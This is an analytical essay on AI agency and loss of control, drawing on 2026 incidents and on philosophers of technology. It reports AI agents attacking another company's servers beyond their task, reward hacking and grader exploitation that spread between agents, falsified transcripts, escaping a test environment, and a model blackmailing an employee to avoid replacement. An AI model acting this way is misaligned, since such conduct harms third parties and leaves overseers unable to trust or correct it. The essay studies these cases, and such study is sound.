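OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". The details support this, since OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and nobody told them to attack another company. Some of them noted in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their assignment. One called it "arguably unauthorized" but weighed that against the goal of finding a solution.

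Other agents came across the same messages and refused to take part, so the situation did not force every agent to join. But the refusals don't prove that each agent considered whether to join, because a language model usually generates text partly at random, so two copies can respond differently to the same messages.

The same report also supports an interpretation in which human decisions explain much more of the incident. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test of 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The company had not applied the safeguards it uses for customers' models. When it later tested a model with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

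Training probably contributed too. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, reports that models had sometimes been rewarded during training after using unintended methods. Staff also had chances to intervene. In late May, one team saw an agent communicating without permission, and in June staff investigated an alert but decided they did not need to stop the test.

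OpenAI says the models acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report also concluded that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things".

Anthropic's incidents are harder to explain by the conditions alone. Its researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. The false instruction about a simulation can therefore explain only part of what happened.

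The two readings are compatible, because one concerns who picked the means and the other concerns who set the task and the rewards. Boeing's engineers had written the rule that MCAS followed in the 737 MAX crashes, but no engineer at OpenAI had written a rule that led the agents to Hugging Face. People supplied some tasks that may have had no solution and a reward for solving them, and the agents worked out the plan. Wiener's bottle factory also had a badly specified goal, but its owner already knew the method it used.

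### Cheating that spreads between agents

The agents in the OpenAI incident influenced one another, and something similar happened at Google DeepMind. According to Import AI (2026), 100 agents had correctly solved 37 of 71 open mathematical problems when one discovered a flaw in the automatic grader. Within half an hour, the group had "solved" the remaining 34. The agents' instructions forbade cheating, but 14 per cent of them cheated, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

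A single incident cannot show why the other agents followed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the design and predictions for each experiment before running it. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. For example, if a test for addition expected 2 + 2 to equal 5, an honest agent would submit a correct program and fail, or report the fault, while a cheating agent would add a line that returned 5 for those two numbers. The instructions prohibited such cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

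The table gives the results for the model that Vaid used most.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked "accepted" | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, but the audit note had a clear effect within its own experiment, where 96 per cent of agents cheated without it. Vaid offers two explanations. The label may act as permission, which would explain why changing it matters so much. The example also gives the agent working code that passes the test, which would explain why many agents copied even a rejected cheat.

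Some agents also cheated without seeing an example. In the first round of one experiment, before any teammate had submitted anything, 33 per cent of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw neither the sentence nor any earlier work. People had thus given the agents a rule and a conflicting standard of success, and many agents followed the standard.

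Vaid then planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' work. Nobody marked the cheat as accepted. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the overall cheating rate after three rounds was 12 per cent instead of 30. In teams, however, 82 per cent still cheated after a warning if the cheat was already recorded as accepted.

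These results may not hold for all models or all kinds of work. About four fifths of the agents were one OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues, using a different setting, found that an earlier Claude model was far more likely than an OpenAI model to copy cheats.

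### Subgoals and final goals

A system pursues a *subgoal* to achieve another goal, and a *final goal* for its own sake. Shakey, for example, fetched a ramp only to reach the block. The distinction matters for control. If an agent breaks into a server only to pass a test, its owner can remove the reason by repairing the test. But repairing the test will not help if access to servers in general has become a final goal.

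Most of the evidence from these incidents points to subgoals. Anthropic says that in its own security incidents, the models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given". Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Many already had the right answer but wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Researchers could check whether the attack was a subgoal by putting agents in the same position in a sealed copy of the test and telling them truthfully that only the answer counts. If they stop, the attack was a subgoal, but if they go on collecting passwords, it has become more than a means of passing the test.

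Some agents drifted from their assignments. OpenAI reports that some stopped reasoning about their own task and looked for whatever might be useful to the group, and one wrote that they had "diverged" from the original challenge. Some took part in experiments that risked failing their own task. These actions don't necessarily show that the agents had a new final goal, because the group was searching for a cheat that would have helped every member. Some of those who took the risk also believed that their own run was already spoiled, so they had little to lose. It would be stronger evidence of a new goal if an agent with a task it could solve gave up its own score to help the others.

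In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson warns that groups of agents that escape control may tend to have ambitious goals, and that individually safe agents are often unsafe together. If so, researchers need to test groups of agents as well as single agents.

A final goal should also last beyond the task in which it appeared. In Vaid's experiments, 70 per cent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent, little more than in the comparison group. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The tendency to cheat seems to have depended mostly on what the agent could see at the time, as one would expect of a subgoal.

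An AI system can have even a lasting final goal that it did not set for itself. The false police tip was Claude's choice, but people had asked it to invent tasks. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a constructed scenario in which Claude kept raising the alarm about a failed safety test after a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive told it to stop. It disobeyed, but its developers had trained it to "do the right thing". Anthropic says a model pursues "its own motivation" when, for example, it protects another model against a user's wishes. To find the source of such a motivation, researchers could train copies of one model on different rewards. If the motivation appears only in the copies whose training rewarded it, people put it there, perhaps without meaning to.

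A workable standard would count a goal as "self-set" if neither the instructions nor the training rewards favoured it, and if the system keeps it from task to task and pursues it even at the expense of its assigned work. Such a goal would still have a cause, as every goal does, in machines and in people. None of these incidents clearly meets the standard. Some failures may not involve a goal at all. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study listed by Anthropic, examines whether AI systems fail by pursuing unintended goals or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal.

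An agent's stated reasons are weak evidence here too, and the records may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated.

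## Is the development of AI itself out of control in the older sense?

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company could pause the runs that had made the attack possible. Ellul and Winner worried about the course of technology as a whole, which is harder to pause. In 2023 Heystee applied their worry to AI and concluded that people who fear that a machine will get out of control have overlooked that technology is already out of control.

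### A future danger or a present one

Heystee is answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue goals that conflict with human goals, and that people would be unable to stop it. In his best-known example, a machine with the goal of making paperclips turns the planet into a paperclip factory.

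Heystee calls something out of control if it works against human interests or purposes and there is "no obvious possibility" of subordinating it to them again. He thinks modern society already fits this description, because it is organized for efficiency and not for any end people chose. He avoids the word "rogue" because it suggests an enemy. In his view, most people cooperate willingly, since their schooling and work teach them to want what technique offers.

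On this view, Bostrom and the Center look for a particular machine that somebody could confine or reprogram, but nobody can switch off the drive for efficiency. They also assume that people can still redirect AI, although calls for a pause do not affect the forces behind it. By placing the loss of control in the future, they imply that people have control today.

Heystee's definition has the same problem as Marcuse's concept of false needs. If people have come to want what technique provides, technique does not work against their interests as they see them.

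Even if Heystee is right about the present, rogue AI could still be a further danger. He more or less accepts this, since he ends by deferring to technical experts on how likely a dangerous superintelligence is. His argument even makes the danger look greater, because a society that cannot restrain any efficient technique will not restrain superintelligence. The two losses of control also differ in whether people can recover from them. Ellul allowed that enough individuals taking a stand might change society's direction, but Bostrom's machine would outwit them each time they tried. Heystee therefore shows at most that rogue AI would not be the first loss of control.

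He also wrote that no particular machine had yet defied people significantly. That is harder to say after the attack on Hugging Face, although the agents were pursuing a goal OpenAI had given them. Because the agents were specific programs running on specific computers, it made sense to look for machines that somebody could confine.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, offer a similar diagnosis but blame the economy. They argue that if an economy is organized around endless growth, the AI that companies develop in it will probably serve growth too, at the expense of human wellbeing. Laws can change an economy more easily than they can change Ellul's technique, and the authors propose caps on resource use and a preference for tools over agents. But they infer too quickly that AI will share the goals of the companies that build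 it. A company that wants to grow can still train a model to refuse paying customers who ask for help with a weapon.

### Winner's mechanisms in AI

Heystee takes over Ellul's account, including its weak explanation of how people lose control. Winner's mechanisms are easier to compare with events.

Job applications are a good example of drift. In June 2025 The New York Times reported that people were submitting about 11,000 applications a minute on LinkedIn, over 45 per cent more than a year earlier, partly because AI made them easy to write. Employers turned to AI to sort through them. An applicant who writes each letter without AI now competes with people who send hundreds, and is in much the same position as a Skolt herder who stayed on skis. Applicants wanted to save time and employers wanted to handle the volume, but neither group intended to create a system in which software writes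 letters for other software to read.

The technological imperative is most obvious in AI's demand for electricity. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for twenty years from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, so that its owner would restart it. The owner had closed the reactor in 2019 because it was losing money. Another reactor at the site partly melted down in 1979, in America's most serious nuclear accident. People who use chatbots don't intend to reopen a nuclear reactor, but data centres need power all day and Microsoft wanted it without carbon emissions. The requirement is still conditional, as Winner said. If companies trained fewer models, they would need less power.

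In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, told his staff that using AI was now a basic expectation and would count in their performance reviews. Teams that wanted more people first had to show why AI could not do the work. Employees had to justify not using the tool. Lütke could reply that he still wanted better work and thought AI was the way to get it. A worse review for someone who did equally good work without AI would be a clear case of reverse adaptation.

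### Attempts to steer

All three mechanisms also operated in technologies that people later managed to redirect, such as American cars. Whether the development of AI is out of control depends more on what happens when somebody tries to slow or stop it.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Despite these measures, agents got out of a secure test environment again, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most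 capable models on 20 September and resumed on 1 October.

That September it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, the company's safety chief said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

These decisions count against Heystee's claim that the forces behind AI do not listen to calls for a pause. He had better evidence in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause and no leading company stopped. But OpenAI's pauses lasted weeks, and the company stopped so that it could continue more safely. Ellul would also have noticed that OpenAI is answering a technical problem with more technique, since it expects AI models to soon do most of its security work, "including defending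 against other models". That alone does not make the remedy a failure of control, because brakes are also technique and they make a car easier to control.

Voters have tried to steer AI from outside the companies. On 3 November 2026, 41 local measures on data centres were on the ballot in ten American states, by CNBC's count. Voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, and its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A town cannot decide what an AI company trains, and the company may build somewhere else. Still, the votes show a side of the technological imperative that is hardly visible in Winner's examples. The people who control the land, water and power a technology needs can make it slower or more expensive to develop, whether or not they care about AI.

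In the most ambitious proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would agree on the limits and loosen them as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

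The proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The Montreal Protocol, by comparison, named particular chemicals and set dates for cutting them. Altman and Brockman have shown they are willing to discuss a limit, which has some value, but so far nobody has had to obey one.

### Competition as a reason and as an excuse

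In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic maintained its commitment to safety had not changed, and that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI to pause.

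Many people in the industry describe the same pressure. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, says that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace on 12 September. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked. It lists competition at home and abroad, the desire for profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a joint effort.

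This closely resembles the process Dafoe described, in which anyone who abstains alone loses out to rivals. But companies that profit from going on also have a reason to blame their rivals. One way to tell these motives apart is to watch how a company responds to an enforceable limit that also binds its competitors. A company that only competition keeps from slowing down should accept the limit, along with inspectors and penalties, so one that lobbies for exceptions probably had other reasons. No government has yet imposed such a limit on how capable AI may become, so the companies' sincerity is largely untested.

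Companies can also be sincere but wrong about their rivals. Technology and Society cites Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, which warned that a new kind of bomb might be possible. The letter helped start the Manhattan Project, which raced to build a bomb before Germany did, but Germany never made a sustained effort to build one. AI companies have better evidence because they can buy and test each other's products, but they know much less about their rivals' unreleased models.

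For now, one company can evidently slow its own work for a few weeks with losses it is willing to accept. It is doubtful that it could do so for a year while others continued, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has tried. The pressure to keep pace is a weaker compulsion than the one Heystee describes, because an agreement could remove it.

### How the two kinds of autonomy could combine

Most of this pressure would exist even if AI systems were passive tools. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains how system-level autonomy could become a worse problem because AI systems can act for themselves. It does not assume that any machine rebels or that AI improves suddenly.

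The argument is that institutions serve people partly because of formal mechanisms, such as elections, and partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they cannot ignore what these people want for long. If AI does more of the work, institutions need people less and have less reason to respond to them. Effects in one area can then spread to others. A company that earns more from AI can spend more on influencing politicians and public opinion, and the resulting laws may help it replace more people. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it, but people could end up with too little influence to reverse the process.

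Artifact-level agency matters here because it makes people replaceable. A speed bump can replace a police officer at one spot on one road, but replacing a department of officials takes machines that can handle unfamiliar cases and choose their own steps. Institutions that compete with each other have a motive to use such machines.

This also changes Ellul's picture. Heystee says that technique turns people into willing participants, which implies that it depends on them. Mumford's hope that people would withdraw from the megamachine assumes that it depends on them too. A government has much less to fear from a general strike if its tax offices and power stations can run without staff.

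However, institutions can stay responsive to people without depending on their work or taxes. Many governments that fund themselves with oil revenue need little from taxpayers and are autocratic, but Norway, already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, has remained one. Politicians court pensioners, who do little paid work, because they vote. Strong institutions may therefore survive a fall in the need for labour, at least if they already exist when it happens. Researchers could look for early signs of declining responsiveness by checking whether employers and governments give workers less attention after AI takes over much of their occupation's work.

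### Does human change set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that people and organizations still largely determine how quickly AI changes society. They expect AI to keep improving fast and call it transformative, but they think its effects will depend more on how quickly organizations adapt. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They accuse many AI chief executives of technological determinism for assuming that superintelligence will remove such obstacles. They say some of the industry's strongest critics share this assumption, because these critics rely mainly on slowing the growth of AI's capabilities to keep society safe.

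They also doubt that AI will soon take over AI research. When they first tested whether agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

Their view is a good answer to anyone who expects society to change as fast as the models do. It is weaker against Winner's argument, because the drift he describes can take decades, as it did with the car. Slow institutions also don't protect against every danger. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted the models involved.

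Kapoor and colleagues want serious institutional reforms to reduce the obstacles, and they ask whether drug testing could become faster. Winner would ask what the reformers are willing to give up. A faster trial that detects side effects just as well serves the original purpose, but if regulators accept weaker evidence because AI produces more drugs than they can test, they have adapted their ends to the means. Where the slow step is a person's approval, removing it may also remove some of the influence that Kulveit and colleagues want people to keep.

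Neely (2026), a consultant, mostly agrees with them in a direct response, *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, but raises a similar objection, that organizations in a hurry often break controls they later wish they had kept. Neely replies that doing nothing is not neutral, because "the tools arrive anyway". In an essay from about 25 years ago, quoted in Technology and Society, Winner complained of the belief that people "must scramble to catch up" with technical developments that nobody can deliberate about. Kapoor and colleagues reject that belief about AI's effects on society, but they largely take rapid progress in the models for granted. OpenAI's pauses suggest that this progress, too, depends partly on what people decide.

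## Is machine agency a break with the past or a difference of degree?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society but call it a tool that people can and should keep under control. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that every earlier technology complemented human thinking, whereas AI emulates it. It accepts that AI may spread slowly, but treats slow adoption as evidence about the institutions that adopt AI, not about AI itself. A transition that took fifty years could therefore still be a break with the past.

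### The case for continuity

Everything AI agents do has some precedent. Machines adjusted their output, learned from examples and set intermediate goals decades before ChatGPT. Many tests of agency also rate systems on a scale instead of sorting them into agents and tools, and a language-model agent rates far higher than a thermostat.

Some recent arguments for continuity concern what the agents still cannot do. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, with Nobel Suhendra, 2026) starts from chess engines. A chess engine works in a closed world, where people have fixed the goal and every situation is a legal position, so it never recognizes that a game is pointless. Archer thinks a language model's world is closed too. The model continues a plot that earlier text began, and it cannot find the plot absurd and question it. Tools or a robot body do not by themselves change this. On this view,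 the attack on Hugging Face showed the limits of the agents' generality, because a truly general intelligence would have questioned the task.

This may explain why a machine cannot take responsibility for what it does. It is a less convincing reason to class AI with earlier tools, since a chess engine, however literally it pursued its goal, could not enter another company's servers. Some of OpenAI's agents also refused to join the attack. Archer could reply that a refusal extends a plot too, but then it is hard to say what a model could do that would count as evidence against his view.

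Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, treats the picture of autonomous machines escaping human oversight as a broken metaphor that misdirects public concern and the law. Metaphors can mislead in this way, but the break-in at Hugging Face would have needed an explanation whatever people called the agents.

The case for continuity is stronger if the comparison includes more than machines. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) cites the philosopher Christian List's view that agency can exist in biological, social or electronic "hardware". If List is right, companies and ministries were agents long before computers existed.

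### Four candidates for a break

Machine agency is a break with the past only if AI agents have a property that earlier technology lacked. The most obvious candidate is the open-ended range of tasks they can take on. Electricity and the computer also had countless uses, but an engineer had to build a motor or write a program for each one. People can use ordinary words to give a language-model agent a job its makers never considered, and no earlier machine could take on such varied work that way.

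Kapoor and colleagues still see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Whether today's agents meet that standard depends on how reliable the assistant has to be.

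Learned rules date back at least to the 1950s, when Samuel's checkers program adjusted its own weights. A standard AI textbook, quoted by Chan and colleagues, treats autonomy as a matter of degree: a system lacks it to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than its own learning. But Samuel could list the features his program considered and read the weight it gave to each, whereas nobody can yet read the rules of a large language model that way.

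Machines have also chosen their own subgoals before, as Shakey did when it fetched a ramp, but programmers had listed everything Shakey could do. An agent that writes and runs its own code is not confined to such a list. Mitchell and colleagues think developers should not build agents that can write and run code without predefined limits. Engineers can limit these agents by restricting what their code can access, as long as the restrictions hold.

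The last candidate for a break with the past is behavior that responds to the people overseeing the machine. A boiler behaves the same whether or not an inspector is present, but Volkswagen's software lowered its cars' emissions when it detected a test. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, played recordings of normal readings to Iranian engineers while it damaged their centrifuges. In both cases, though, people had written the deception into the program.

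Archer mentions an Anthropic model that blackmailed an employee to avoid being replaced. This happened in a test with a fictional company, and the researchers had left the model few other ways to stay in use, but they had not programmed it to blackmail anyone. The nearest precedent among earlier programs may be an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, in which small programs copied themselves and evolved. He tested mutants separately and removed any that copied themselves faster than their parents. Some evolved to recognize the test and stop copying until it was over. This took no planning, because selection kept the programs that happened to do it. A language-model agent, by contrast, can work out how to influence an overseer within a single task, from what it has read about that person.

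Companies already have all four properties, since they take on unfamiliar tasks, learn, set their own subgoals and behave differently when an inspector visits. AI systems are the first machines to combine all four to this extent, and people can run thousands of copies of one at once.

### When a difference of degree is enough

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will become far more capable than people without a sudden jump. It compares this progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

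A small difference can also matter a lot if it crosses a threshold. Suppose 1,000 people have a disease and each infects 0.9 others on average. The fiftieth round of infection produces about 5 new cases. If each person infects 1.1 others instead, it produces about 117,000. Supervision has a threshold too. Staff who can check 100 actions a day can keep up with an agent that takes 90, but if it takes 1,000, 900 go unchecked.

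Chess shows how gradual progress can change a person's role completely. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which a person and a computer play as a team, and argued that such teams beat the strongest computer playing alone. Chess programs kept improving, and around 2013, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the person stopped adding anything to the team.

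Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like chess. In passages quoted by the AI Futures Project, they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that people are already close to the limit in these fields because so much depends on chance. The AI Futures Project agrees that limits exist but sees no reason they should be at the human level.

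Lawmakers often set a fixed cutoff where the underlying difference is one of degree, as they do with the voting age. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) argues that Western law offers only two main categories, things and persons, and that an agent that negotiates contracts for its owner fits neither comfortably. Idaho and Utah have declared that AI is not a legal person, but this leaves open what duties should apply to an AI that negotiates.

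### A dilemma for arguments from history

People who expect AI to turn out well often point out that societies survived earlier technologies. If this is supposed to show that people will keep control of AI, it faces a dilemma:

- If Ellul was right, technology escaped human control long ago. AI is then not the first technology beyond control, but the record no longer reassures anyone, because it is not a record of successful control.
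- If Ellul was wrong, people have kept control, but of things such as looms and power stations, which pursued no goals. Their success may not extend to machines that do.

Sceptics can accept the first possibility and still find the record reassuring. If nobody has controlled technology since 1800, people have evidently survived without that control and, by some measures, done well. In that time the world's population has grown from about 1 billion to more than 8 billion, and average life expectancy has more than doubled.

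But people may have done well because the system needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could end that need. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such forecasts assume unhindered technological progress, which is unlikely because technology develops within a wider society. That is a good reason to expect delays and setbacks, but institutions might still stop needing people if AI eventually did most of the work.

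The second possibility is too simple as well, because people have controlled things that pursue goals. Farmers manage bulls, and governments regulate companies. In *But AI is Different*, a forum post written with help from Claude, AgentMa (2026) adds that people have controlled coerced populations for millennia. But that control took constant violence and sometimes failed, as when enslaved people in Haiti overthrew their masters and won independence in 1804. Harari also fears a different situation, in which the people in charge are less intelligent than what they control. Companies are a closer comparison, because a large company can know far more about its business than its regulators do, and governments have had mixed success controlling them.

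Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give another reason to think past control is relevant. They argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, so institutions have many points at which to intervene. Many limits on an AI system's power also lie outside it, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a bank can require a second person to approve large payments, however capable the program that requests them. Such limits are a sensible way to reduce harm, but they work only while the agent cannot get around them, and agents got around limits in several of the 2026 incidents.

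### Ways between the horns

People have given up some technologies and not others, depending largely on the cost, so the dilemma is wrong to treat control as all or nothing. It also combines two questions that need different evidence. Whether people can slow the development of AI depends on companies and governments, whose motives are much the same whether or not the product has goals, so the history of CFCs and nuclear weapons is relevant. But the history of CFCs does not help answer whether people can correct an AI system that is already running. Autopilots and trading programs are better evidence for that, and the recent behaviour of AI agents is better still.

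*Understanding AI as a social technology* suggests comparing AI with markets and bureaucracies. It quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who describes them as vast, inhuman systems of information-processing with an "implacable drive" to expand. Shalizi chose "drive" because "agenda" and "purpose" seemed too human. These systems have made decisions about people's lives for centuries, so they resemble AI agents more than a steam engine does. They have brought enormous gains in wealth as well as terrible suffering, and people have had to reform them repeatedly. But they run on human work, so even this comparison becomes less reliable if AI takes over that work.

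### How the comparison class drives the estimate

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on which past cases count as similar. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of an event from few cases. If it happened *s* times in *n* similar cases, the chance that it happens in the next one is

(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

The rule treats every possible frequency as equally likely before anyone looks at the cases. In effect, it adds two imaginary cases, one with the event and one without.

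| Comparison class | Cases | Disasters | Estimate for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All major technologies | 40 | 0 | 1/42, or about 2.4% |
| Technologies that share the relevant property, such as choosing subgoals | 4 | 0 | 1/6, or about 17% |
| Technologies that share every important property of AI | 0 | 0 | 1/2, or 50% |

Neither class contains a disaster. The second estimate is seven times the first only because 36 harmless technologies no longer count as evidence.

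The 50 per cent in the last row comes from having no cases to go on, so it is not evidence that AI is dangerous. For the same reason, the rule would give a 50 per cent chance that AI will end all disease. The figure also depends on how many outcomes people distinguish. With three (disaster, great benefit and neither), the corresponding version of the rule gives each a chance of one third.

The rows can be combined. Someone who has looked at the record and still thinks the property is as likely to matter as not can average the first two estimates, which gives about 9.5 per cent. The argument is then about how likely the property is to matter, and experiments can help estimate that.

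The class of 40 has a further weakness if "disaster" means human extinction. The count had to be zero, because nobody would be left to count after an extinction.

Real estimates vary even more than the invented ones. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of the risk that AI destroys humanity, finds no historical precedents or close analogies for calibrating that risk. It links a scenario with a risk below 0.01 per cent to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, and reports estimates of about 10 to 25 per cent from heads of AI companies. It also cites research that found two camps of experts, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Experts who see AI as a tool thus tend to give very different estimates of the danger from those who see it as an agent.

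*Dark Speculation* (2025) contrasts AI with medicine. Regulators assessing a new drug already know that it might damage the liver, so they mainly need to find out how often it does. With AI, some of the possible harms may be ones that nobody has imagined, so regulators can't yet measure how often they occur.

AgentMa suspects that "AI is different" has become a way to dismiss any unwelcome comparison. If past cases never apply because a future system will be intelligent enough to overcome any obstacle, no observation can count against the claim. One commenter replied that a clear mechanism can outweigh history. Television and electricity did not automate all mental work, but the commenter argued that nobody had a good explanation of how they could, while there is a good explanation of how AI could.

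The AI Futures Project makes a similar point about the early days of covid. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described a dispute between "growthers", who extrapolated from the rising number of cases, and "base-raters", who thought very bad outcomes unlikely because most of the world changes slowly most of the time. The growthers were right. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that other alarms were false, such as the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, when some people feared poisonous gas in its tail.

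Both alarms rested on a mechanism that people could check. Doctors could count covid cases and see them multiply, and astronomers knew that the comet's tail was far too thin to poison anyone. AgentMa's criticism is therefore fair against appeals to a superintelligence that can get around anything. It does not apply to the claim that AI agents change their behaviour when they think someone is watching, because researchers can test that on existing models.
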